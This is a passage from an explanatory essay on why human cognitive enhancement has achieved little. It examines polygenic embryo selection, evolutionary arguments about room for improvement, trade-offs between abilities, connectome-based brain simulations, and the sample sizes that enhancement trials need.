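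Neuroscience contributed almost nothing to any of this. Schools existed for thousands of years before anyone had seen a neuron, and Bostrom noted in 2006 that neuroscience had given teachers few tools they could use directly.

### What a polygenic score contains

Companies now offer to raise intelligence through embryo selection, which uses a great deal of biological data but hardly any understanding of the brain. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, and parents can have a few cells from each embryo tested before choosing which to implant. The test can include a polygenic score, a prediction based on the combined effects of thousands of genetic variants.

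To build the score, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. At a given point in the genome, some people have one chemical letter and some have another. Suppose that each copy of the letter G at that point goes with an IQ 0.03 points higher on average. The weight of that variant is then 0.03, and since people inherit one copy from each parent, it adds 0, 0.03 or 0.06 points:

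score = (weight₁ × copies₁) + (weight₂ × copies₂) + …

The weights are correlations. A variant may have no effect itself but sit close to one that does, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Researchers can include it in the sum without knowing whether it affects synapses, blood vessels or anything else.

Some of the correlation comes from the home rather than the child's own biology. Parents provide both genes and a home, so a variant that is common among parents who read to their children will predict higher scores whether or not it affects the child's brain. Embryos from one couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction does not help in choosing among them. The relevant test of a genetic score is therefore how well it predicts differences between siblings.

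### The best of ten embryos

*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint from the company Herasight, describes a genetic score that explained 16.4% of the variation in British volunteers' results on a reasoning test, a correlation of about 0.41. A later study, also by researchers whose score is sold commercially, estimated an association of about 0.45 within families after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. This means that a sibling whose genetic score is one standard deviation higher than another's is, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher in ability.

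The expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos then follows in a few steps. In a random sample of ten from a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores spread only about 0.71 times as widely as those of unrelated people. An IQ test has a standard deviation of 15, so:

expected gain = 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15 ≈ 7 IQ points

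This is the gain over picking one of the same ten embryos at random. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, which reduces the 1.54 to 1.16 and the gain to between 5 and 6 points. The best of a hundred embryos is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so going from ten embryos to a hundred would increase the gain by only about 60%.

Published estimates for ten embryos differ mainly because they are based on different scores. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considered a hypothetical score that captured all the relevant genetic variation. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a real score of the time and simulated the embryos by recombining the DNA of 919 young Greek men. The blog posts *Embryo selection* and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic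 embryo selection* estimated the most that scores of this kind could achieve.

| Estimate | Score assumed | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Perfect | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo selection* | Upper limit | 9 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | Explains 4.3% of variation | About 3 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | Best achievable | 6 points |
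| Calculation above | Within-family association of 0.45 | About 7 points |

The sellers' figure is higher than the critic's estimate of the best anyone could do. Much of the difference may come from the correction for unreliable tests. With the uncorrected 0.41, which still includes the effects of the home, the same formula gives 6.7 points, and the true uncorrected figure within families should be lower. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability, not the score on a two-minute quiz, but its size depends on how unreliable one thinks the quiz was.

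Advertising can make the gain look twice as large. *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the company projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) describes the figure as a gap between a couple's embryos. If that is the distance from the highest-scoring embryo to the lowest, the best is only about 7 points above the average, which agrees with the calculation. The average is the better baseline because a couple choosing at random would not reliably pick the lowest.

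### Why the real gain may be smaller

These are all averages, and an individual child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case in which the score explains 15% of the variation in IQ and, together with the parents' IQs, captures everything heritable. A child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos, would have an expected IQ of about 106, but their actual IQ could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125. They would still have about a one in four chance of being below the population average.

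They also tried the method on height in 28 large families with grown children, treating the siblings as if they had been embryos. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five that child was shorter than the family's average. The score explained about a quarter of the variation in height, which is more than any existing score explains for intelligence.

If parents give equal weight to four unrelated traits when choosing an embryo, the gain on each falls by half, which would turn 7 IQ points into 3.5. Older mothers also have fewer embryos to choose from, since about 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40. Scores predict less well in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people whose data was used to build them. In the later study of within-family prediction, about two-thirds of the effect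 remained among African Americans.

A genetic variant associated with higher IQ may also have other effects. Karavani and colleagues warned that selecting for IQ could raise the risk of autism and anorexia, which are both positively genetically correlated with IQ. The later study found mostly beneficial associations with health and no substantial harmful ones. That is somewhat reassuring, but people selling a score have an interest in finding it harmless, and rare harms are hard to detect.

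Nobody has selected embryos for IQ and then tested the children against a control group, which is the largest gap in the evidence. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, describes polygenic screening as experimental and says that most of the data come from models. Comparing adult siblings is a good substitute because siblings inherit their parents' genes at random, but it does not test the effects of IVF or of selecting an embryo. The evidence that a score predicts differences between siblings is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular promise about a baby.

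Companies are selling polygenic embryo screening anyway. *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (CBS News, December 2026) reports that Nucleus screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits including height, eye colour and intelligence. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, says that fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care and that professional societies say it is not ready. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that the companies' promises have divided scientists.

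Embryo selection changes which child is born and raises no one above their own earlier level. Even if it works as advertised, then, it is not enhancement in the sense used for drugs and training. But it shows how someone might produce more intelligent people without knowing what makes them intelligent.

### What biology contributed

In each case, people judged methods largely by their results, much as engineers do when they train a neural network. Marine and Kimball counted goitres, schools kept methods that seemed to help pupils learn, and researchers used test results to set the weights in polygenic scores.

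Biology still mattered. Doctors had a reason to try iodine because they knew the thyroid needs it, and knowing when a fetus depends on its mother's thyroid hormone explains why women need iodine before they conceive. As with orexin, researchers had identified something specific that was missing and could replace it. Embryo selection depends on IVF, cheap DNA sequencing and the rules of inheritance. Many of the genetic variants used in the scores lie near genes active in neurons, but the predictions would be just as accurate if nobody knew this.

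Gene editing would need much more of that missing knowledge than embryo selection does. Embryos can be chosen using variants that are associated with higher IQ, but an editor must know which variants cause the difference, or the edit may change a nearby variant that has no effect on IQ. The editor would also have to change many variants, because each has a small effect. Prince (2026) reports in *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* that no empirical evidence yet suggests gene modification can enhance human cognition, and that most of the successes have been in animals.

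## Whether evolution has left little room for improvement

In 26 of the 47 kinds of mice on Lee's list, researchers improved memory by deleting a gene. Mutations disable genes all the time, so a species with many millions of animals must have produced such mice repeatedly, yet ordinary mice still have the genes. This suggests one explanation for the poor record of cognitive enhancement. A simple change that made animals smarter without any drawback would already have spread, so any simple change that researchers discover now probably has a drawback.

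### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this reasoning into a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and it resembles the old advice not to remove a fence until you know why someone built it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) gave an older, blunter version of this argument in *Algernon's Law*, writing that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". In a story by Daniel Keyes, Algernon is a laboratory mouse whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. Yudkowsky offered the law as a rule of thumb that clever designers could get around, and he later added the word "probably" in a message to a mailing list (Yudkowsky 2002).

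The argument's strength depends on how fast a helpful mutation spreads. If one in 10,000 copies of a gene carries the mutation, and each mutated copy raises a person's number of surviving children by a fraction s, half of all copies will carry it after about 9.2 ÷ s generations. A mutation that helps only people who inherit it from both parents spreads far more slowly, because almost nobody has two copies while it is rare.

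| Gain in surviving children | Generations if each copy helps | Generations if only two copies together help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,200 (230,000 years) | 10 million |
| 1% | 920 (23,000 years) | 1 million |
| 10% | About 100 (2,500 years) | 100,000 |

The figure of 9,200 comes from Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the 2008 chapter. They describe it as the time for a recessive mutation, one that needs two copies to have an effect, but it is correct only if a single copy helps.

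A mutation with a large benefit would spread within a few thousand years, which makes Algernon's law reasonable for major improvements. A mutation with a 0.1% benefit could have appeared early in the history of our species and still be spreading. But it would more probably have vanished, since a new mutation with so small a benefit has only about a 1 in 500 chance of surviving its first generations.

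The right-hand column also helps explain the mice. An animal with one working copy of a gene is often normal, so a deletion may improve memory only when both copies are missing. Natural selection would hardly act on such a deletion while it was rare, even if it had no drawbacks. But wild mice often breed with relatives, which brings two copies of the deletion together sooner, so this probably explains only some of the 26.

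### Three ways to meet the challenge

Evolution may have left room for an enhancement if conditions have changed since our ancestors evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, a brain that used a tenth more energy would need another 40 kilocalories, or about half a slice of bread. That might have been a serious burden for people who often went hungry, but it would hardly matter to most people now. The width of the birth canal also used to limit the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit.

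The demands on people have changed too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that methylphenidate and amphetamine increase focus at the expense of awareness of one's surroundings, a trade-off that suits office work but would be dangerous near predators. This would explain why evolution had not already produced the same effect, yet methylphenidate helps rested adults only slightly. Such an explanation removes one reason to expect a drug to fail, but it doesn't show that the drug works. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about modafinil, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. The same caution applies to orexin drugs that healthy people might take to sleep less.

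A second kind of answer is that natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, which may not be the traits people want. Contraceptives, for example, are an obvious improvement by our standards even though they reduce the number of descendants. For a memory drug, Bostrom and colleagues would want a plausible account of how better memory reduced the number of descendants, and a reason to think the drawback acceptable. The Doogie mice fail this test because they are also more sensitive to pain, which people would not want either.

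Finally, some improvements cannot arise by mutation. Iodine is an element, so people in iodine-poor valleys could not evolve the ability to make it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that one must also rule out other ways of evolving the same result. A thyroid might, for instance, use scarce iodine more efficiently. The thyroids of older Americans had adapted to scarcity before iodised salt arrived, but evidently not enough to protect every fetus.

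Evolution may also fail to reach an improvement because the intermediate steps are harmful. For example, losing the appendix might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection could have kept it from shrinking away. Someone who can make several changes at once can skip the harmful steps.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes evolution has made organisms optimal, which it has not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their three answers to the challenge list the ways evolution falls short of the optimum. They add that anyone who overestimates evolution will reject some good proposals but can be more confident in those that pass. This reply is fair, but it makes the challenge a way to sort proposals and leaves open how many will fail.

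### Trade-offs within and between abilities

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked in 2011 why people are not smarter already, and answered that mental abilities involve two kinds of trade-off. One arises within a single task. Suppose someone is naming as many animals as possible, one group at a time, starting with pets. New names come quickly at first and then dry up, and it takes 5 seconds to think of another group. If the person stays with each group for t seconds, a simple formula for the rate of success is

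rate = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) ÷ (t + 5)

The rate is 0.091 for someone who gives up after 1.5 seconds, 0.104 after 3 seconds and 0.088 after 6. A drug that doubled persistence would raise the first person's rate and lower the second's. This produces an inverted U without involving receptors, and the best time to give up depends on the task. It fits the chess trial, where players on stimulants thought for longer and more of them ran out of time.

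The other trade-off is between abilities. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of some resource, and a person's score on each is the square root of its share. An even split gives a score of 7.07 on each. Moving ten units from one ability to the other raises one score by 0.67 and lowers the other by 0.75. Hills and Hertwig stress that once selection has found the best balance, any further shift loses more than it gains.

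But the same shift could benefit anyone who cares more about one ability than the other. It lowers the total by only half a per cent, and an accountant might accept a worse sense of direction in return for better arithmetic. Large shifts lower the total much more, by 11% for a split of 90 to 10.

The human evidence cited for the theory is weaker than the theory itself. One example is a single extraordinary case, Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian with an apparently limitless memory who had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. Another is that people with high working memory capacity are more likely to miss their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore, but they had been asked to ignore that conversation.

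### Competition, nonlinearity and the cost of focus

Colzato and colleagues base a similar argument on two principles. Neural competition means that brain functions compete for limited resources, so strengthening one leaves less for others. Nonlinearity means that a treatment's effect depends on where a person starts, as the inverted-U relation for dopamine implies. Researchers use blink rate as a rough sign of dopamine activity, and in one study Colzato and colleagues cite, people who blinked at a medium rate did best at a brainstorming task. Putting people in a good mood, which may raise dopamine, helped those who blinked rarely but made no difference to those who blinked at a medium rate.

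A drug's effect on memory can also depend on when people take it. Valium impairs memory for what people learn after taking it but can improve memory for what they learned just before. It would be hard to call such a drug simply good or bad for memory, and Colzato and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a treatment that improves memory or thinking in general.

The nonlinearity principle also suggests that people near the top of the ability range should gain least. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* (Krause, Dresler and colleagues, 2019) reports that random noise stimulation did not change the performance of the world champion in mental calculation on very hard arithmetic. The principle predicts this result, but it would also occur if the stimulation had no effect on anyone.

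Their main example of competition is between holding a goal steady and switching to another. Laboratories measure both with one task, in which a digit's colour tells people whether to judge if it is odd or if it is greater than five. Both judgements use the same two keys. People are slower when the task has just changed, and a small delay is a sign of flexibility. They are also slower when the two judgements call for different keys, and a small delay there is a sign of stability, because the other task is not interfering. If flexibility and stability compete, people who improve on one measure should get worse on the other.

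Some experiments have found a trade-off between focus and flexibility. In *Control dilemma*, conditions that made people more stable made them less flexible, and a model with a single setting for both fitted the results best. Held, Goris and Braem (2026), in *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability*, tested 412 people and found that those with autism or strong autistic traits tended to experience less interference, but their performance suffered more when they switched tasks. But Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference*, found that a model with two separate settings predicted behaviour best, with trade-offs that varied between people and situations. In another series of experiments, the trade-off appeared in the first block of trials and had gradually faded by the fourth. So there is often some trade-off, but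 practice seems able to reduce it.

Colzato and colleagues also argue that methylphenidate makes the contents of working memory more stable and harder to update. But in the pooled trials of rested adults, the drug's average effect on updating was close to zero.

### Must every gain have a cost?

Colzato and colleagues go further and suggest that the brain may be a zero-sum system, in which the gains and losses from an enhancement cancel out. They infer this from the brain's limited capacity, but it does not follow, because a limit at one moment need not be permanent. A kitchen with one cook can produce only so many meals an hour, yet sharper knives will increase the number without making any dish worse.

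Luber (2014), in *Neuroenhancement by noninvasive brain stimulation is not a net zero-sum proposition*, uses learning to argue that a gain in one ability need not be offset by an equal loss in another. Driving takes all of a beginner's attention, but an experienced driver can hold a conversation at the same time. Luber also compares two ways of making faster decisions, using a standard model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. With one set of starting values, the person is right 88% of the time. Halving the threshold cuts the average decision time by 70% but lowers accuracy to 73%, whereas gathering evidence 50% faster improves both, cutting the time by about 20% and raising accuracy to 95%.

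Luber and a colleague had earlier reviewed 62 studies in which magnetic pulses through the scalp improved performance. In 26 of them, the pulses seemed to work by suppressing a competing process. In one of these, people noticed more objects on one side of their vision and fewer on the other. Even among these 26, it was often hard to identify anything the pulses made worse. When people searched for a tilted x among other xs, for instance, the pulses apparently suppressed a habit of mentally straightening the letters, a habit that practice would have removed anyway.

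In more than half of the 62 studies, reallocation did not seem to explain the benefit, but this does not prove that gains without drawbacks are common. One of Luber's best examples, faster reactions with no loss of accuracy, comes from sleep-deprived people, so the pulses may only have restored normal performance. *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement* notes that most stimulation studies test only one or two tasks, so losses in other abilities may also have gone unnoticed.

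But unnoticed losses are not enough to defend the zero-sum claim. Colzato and colleagues say that a loss may be too small to detect, or may affect a function nobody tested. If one of these explanations is accepted every time a study finds no loss, no experiment could count against the claim. They accurately describe their supporting examples as "selective", and those examples show that losses can occur, but not that they must.

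Ordinary test scores also count against the idea that everyone has the same fixed total of mental ability. If everyone divided the same total among four equally variable abilities, people who were better at one would tend to be worse at the others, with an average correlation of −1/3. But the correlations between mental tests are positive, which shows that the total differs from person to person. Each person may still face trade-offs, just as rich people can own both bigger houses and better cars although everyone has a budget. Schooling raised scores on every broad type of test, which suggests that a person's total can also grow.

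### People of very high ability

IQ tests are scaled so that about one person in 44 scores above 130. These people's brains have the same kinds of cells and neurotransmitters as everyone else's. If higher intelligence always came with serious biological drawbacks, they should be less healthy than average, but as a group they are healthier.

*Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* cites a meta-analysis of 16 long-term studies, in which each additional standard deviation (15 points) of childhood IQ was associated with a 21% lower risk of death during the follow-up. If that reduction compounds, a child with an IQ of 130 has a 38% lower risk than a child with an IQ of 100. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* reports that the risk keeps falling across the full range of scores, with no sign of a point beyond which more intelligence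 becomes harmful.

The largest of these studies linked the military test results of 2.28 million Israeli teenagers to later deaths. The lowest-scoring fifth died at 1.84 times the rate of the highest-scoring fifth, according to *Cognitive function in adolescence and the risk for premature diabetes*, though the gap shrank after adjustment for education, body weight and other differences. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* reports that a Scottish study, which followed 65,765 people from age 11 to 79, found the same pattern for every major cause of death, although for cancer only in smoking-related types. *The association between IQ in adolescence and a range of health outcomes* mentions a rare exception from a study of almost a million Swedish men, in which skin cancer was more common among those with higher scores.

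None of this shows that intelligence itself protects people. Clever children are less likely to smoke and more likely to get safe, well-paid jobs, and a healthy childhood may improve both the brain and the rest of the body. The studies also took place in rich countries in the past century, so they cannot rule out disadvantages that mattered when food was scarce. Such disadvantages would matter little for an enhancement used where food is plentiful.

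The evidence counts strongly against the idea that average intelligence is close to the best a human brain can sustain, but it is much less informative about how to raise intelligence.

### Why cheap improvements can remain

If the disadvantages of higher ability are so small, why has selection not already made everyone that clever? *What genome-wide association studies reveal* attributes roughly 50% to 70% of the variation in adult intelligence to inherited differences, so selection has had ample variation to act on.

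Part of the answer is that most individual variants have very small effects. Suppose that 15 extra IQ points raised the number of surviving children by 10%, which would be a large advantage. A variant worth 0.03 points, like the one in the earlier polygenic score example, would then raise it by only 0.02%. By the formula above, such a variant would need 46,000 generations, or more than a million years, to spread from a frequency of 1 in 10,000 to one half.

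New harmful mutations also keep appearing. The biologist Gerald Crabtree (2012), in *Our Fragile Intellect*, argued that intellectual ability depends on so many genes that random mutations can easily damage it. Suppose mutation spoils a given gene in one sperm or egg in 100,000, and each spoiled copy reduces the number of surviving children by 0.1%. New faults then balance those that selection removes when the share of faulty copies is

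0.00001 ÷ 0.001 = 1%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 genes affect thinking, that everyone has two copies of each, and that the average person carries about 100 slightly faulty copies. By chance, most people would carry between 80 and 120. Someone with 80 could think better than someone with 120, with no disadvantage in return. Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in intelligence comes from mutations like these. To the extent that it does, raising intelligence would mean repairing many small faults, and the evolutionary optimality challenge is easy to answer.

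### Dials that evolution could already turn

Evolution therefore explains best why it is hard to improve the brain by changing one simple quantity, such as the amount of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, the number of NR2B subunits or the hours spent asleep. Mutations can raise or lower each of these, and in healthy people selection has probably brought them close to a good compromise. Yudkowsky argued in a 2002 message that complex organisms are not necessarily harder to improve, because a single mutation in a controlling gene can adjust many parts at once. This gives drug developers more targets, but selection has had a long time to act on the same ones.

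The evolutionary argument gives only a reason to expect drawbacks and doesn't show what they are. Researchers found none in mice without RGS14. Alcino Silva, a specialist in memory enhancement who did not take part in that work, still told Scientific American that improving one thing probably causes deficits in others. He was relying on the general argument, and his claim will remain a suspicion until someone finds a deficit.

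The argument is much weaker for changes to thousands of genetic variants at once, and it hardly applies to electronics. No animal could have evolved an implant that records brain activity and stimulates the brain when memory is failing, so this kind of closed-loop device meets the challenge as easily as iodine does. Nobody has shown that such a device makes healthy people smarter, but a lack of room for improvement cannot be the reason.

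## Missing knowledge, blunt tools or slow trials

If evolution has left room for a smarter human brain, something else must explain why drugs, electrical stimulation and exercises have done so little. Neuroscientists may not know which changes would help. They may know roughly, but lack tools precise enough to make those changes. Or effective treatments may already exist, but trials may have been too few or too small to identify them.

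These explanations lead to different predictions. If the obstacle is missing knowledge, even precise interventions will often go wrong, and successes will come where researchers have firmly established the cause of a problem. If it is blunt tools, gains should be large wherever researchers can make exactly the change they want, as in genetically altered animals. If it is slow trials, larger trials should reveal more benefits.

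### A microprocessor as a test animal

Nobody knows how the brain computes, so it is hard to check whether the methods of neuroscience are leading towards the correct account. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console.

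Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain.

They began with the equivalent of brain damage, jamming each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checking whether each game could still draw its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. About 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results like those from a damaged brain might conclude that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong were specialized for that game.

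Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because each transistor belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two digits, and none is specialised for a game. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only game tested that subtracts two numbers while starting up. Damage to the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong, even though the circuit isn't specific to that game and an untested game might need it too.

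Other methods also gave results that resembled findings about the brain. Some transistors switched on more often after the screen displayed a pixel of a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But the researchers knew that none of the five transistors they gave as examples directly controlled brightness. Activity averaged over parts of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others.

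The simulation relied on a complete wiring diagram of the chip. But an algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. None of the analyses revealed the basic cycle that engineering students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

The experiment has limits, many of which Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Brains differ from processors in many ways, and damage to one neuron rarely takes away any of an animal's abilities. The researchers studied only the start-up of three games. They could have learned more by controlling exactly which instructions the chip was running, or by using theory to decide what to look for, such as adders. Good neuroscientists design experiments around theories, so the study is a stronger criticism of collecting data and hoping for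 insight than of neuroscience as a whole.

Improving the chip would not always require understanding it, either. One of the analyses found activity that followed the chip's clock, the signal that sets how many steps it takes each second. Someone who knew only that could make the chip faster by speeding up the clock, until the transistors could no longer switch fast enough and the program crashed. But the 6502 has no circuit for multiplication, so programs have to multiply using additions. To build in a multiplication circuit, an engineer would need to know how the existing circuits work together. Stimulants and orexin drugs are more like changing the clock speed, while a large gain in reasoning may be more like building in the multiplication circuit.

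### Burnt-out parts and mistuned ones

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical radios, remove parts one at a time and catalogue the effects. They could repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because they would see that the part was black in the broken radio and red in the others, and replace it. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune. In that case no part looks damaged and every connection is intact, so Lazebnik thought the biologists would fix it only by luck.

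Narcolepsy resembles a burnt-out part in a radio. Enhancing a healthy brain is harder than retuning a radio, because the brain already works and nobody has a better one to compare it with, part by part.

Lazebnik's radio stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram was missing. An engineer's diagram shows the strength of each component as well as the connections, but most maps of nervous systems show the connections and omit much of the rest.

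### What wiring diagrams can predict

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that the map still had a large gap in the nerve cord. It also suggests that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring map predicts its neurons' responses to one another. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. They then compared these measurements with a simulation based on the wiring. Pairs predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more, but overall the predictions were worse than guessing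 the average response for every pair (an R² below zero). They remained poor even after the researchers fitted the strength of each connection to the measurements.

This is partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, though still poorly. Simulations of parts of the worm have since improved. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* appeared in December 2025, nearly forty years after the first map of the worm's wiring.

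The fruit fly's map has been more useful. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) covers the whole brain, which has 139,255 neurons according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated nearly all of them as simple units that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. They took the connections from the map and adjusted only one number. They then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, and tested the predictions by activating the same cells in living flies.

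The simulation was right more than 90% of the time, but only 14 of the 106 types trigger the movement, so always answering "no" would be right 87% of the time. More impressively, 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct. It missed four of the 14 types that trigger the movement. In an earlier comparison, it had also missed a type that probably works by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibition has nothing to suppress.

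Knowing what a circuit is for helps too. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and set its 734 unknown values by training it to detect motion in videos. Its predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. With random values, the network could still predict which cells prefer light and which prefer dark, but it predicted their preferred direction of motion poorly. The researchers needed to know both the wiring and the task, and nobody can state the task of the human frontal lobes that precisely.

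A more recent map includes the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, connected a simulation based on this map to a simulated body. Without any training, the simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas, compared with 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which.

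The result is remarkable, but the wiring contributed less to it than these figures suggest. The researchers wrote the steering rule themselves, and the network mainly supplied one number, the balance between neurons that favour approach and neurons that favour avoidance. In a simpler arena, the fly with shuffled wiring found most of the sources once the researchers set that number by hand. In separate tests, only seven of 15 pathways with known functions passed every check. Some of the others failed because the map omits electrical connections between neurons, or because the network lacks the background activity of a living one.

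Even the comparison with shuffled wiring can mislead. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) studied simulations of learning in the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells. The real wiring was 0.09 more accurate than a shuffled version when Liu chose the best cell properties for each network separately, but 0.09 less accurate when Liu allowed only properties consistent with independent data. With the mix of active cells that imaging suggests, the simulation with real wiring failed to learn at all. Flies do learn, so the simulation is probably wrong. Other conclusions held in every comparison, including that separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improve learning.

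The largest wiring map of mammalian brain tissue that also includes recordings of neural activity covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. In 1979, Francis Crick gave such a map as an example of something impossible. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing them. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have checked only some of the neurons for errors.

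An early finding is that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect with each other, across the layers and areas of the visual cortex. But researchers do not yet rely mainly on wiring to predict what these neurons will do. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model that learned to predict neural responses in mice from recorded activity.

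These researchers tested how well wiring predicts what an animal already does, and none of them tried to make an animal smarter. An accurate simulation could help with enhancement even if nobody understood it, because people could try thousands of changes in it and keep the ones that worked. Liu's results suggest that doing this too early is risky, since a change might improve the simulation only because someone had guessed the cell properties wrongly.

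### What a pill cannot do

A pill reaches every part of the brain that has the right receptor. Husain and Mehta explain in *Cognitive enhancement by drugs in health and disease* that the effects are hard to predict because dopamine can have opposite effects at its D1 and D2 receptors, and different effects in neighbouring regions. Serotonin acts through 17 kinds of receptor.

The timing of noradrenaline release also matters. The cells that release it fire at a steady background rate and in short bursts when something important happens. People respond best when these bursts occur, which requires a moderate background rate. A pill that raises noradrenaline for hours cannot deliver a burst at the moment a driver sees a child step into the road.

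No existing tool can change chosen synapses across a human brain. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so a device that altered a million every second would need about three years to reach them all. Its users might need to change only a small fraction, but they would have to know which ones. That knowledge is missing partly because measuring tools are too blunt. Microscopists can map synapses in detail only after cutting up a dead brain, and a map of one person's memories would be of little use for changing another person's brain.

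More precise tools have not been enough so far. Implanted electrodes act on a far smaller region than a pill does, yet they made memory worse in Joshua Jacobs's epilepsy patients, and the memory prosthesis did little for people with intact memory. But even a fine electrode affects many neurons at once, so these results do not show what a much more precise tool could do.

### How many people a trial needs

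Suppose a trial has *n* people in each of two groups. Chance makes the gap between the group averages vary by about √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations. By the usual convention, researchers call a result significant if the gap is at least 1.96 times that amount. To have an 80% chance of reaching this mark, the true effect must lie another 0.84 times the same amount above it. So:

SMD = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n)

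n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ SMD²

| True effect (SMD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a trial needs. To detect an SMD of 0.2, roughly the estimate for methylphenidate, a trial needs 784 people in total, but Farah found that enhancement studies rarely had more than 50. A trial that tests everyone both on and off the drug needs only about 118 people if their scores on the two days have a correlation of 0.7. Researchers cannot use this design for training or schooling, because people still know what they learned when they take the second test.

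Small trials also make it more likely that a reported success is false. Suppose that five of 100 possible treatments have a true SMD of 0.2 and the rest do nothing. Testing each with 25 people per group would produce, on average, about 0.5 true positives and two or three false positives. With 392 people per group, there would be four true positives and still two or three false ones. Testing all 100 treatments at that size would require more than 78,000 volunteers, and nobody has carried out such a search.

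### Who would pay for the trial?

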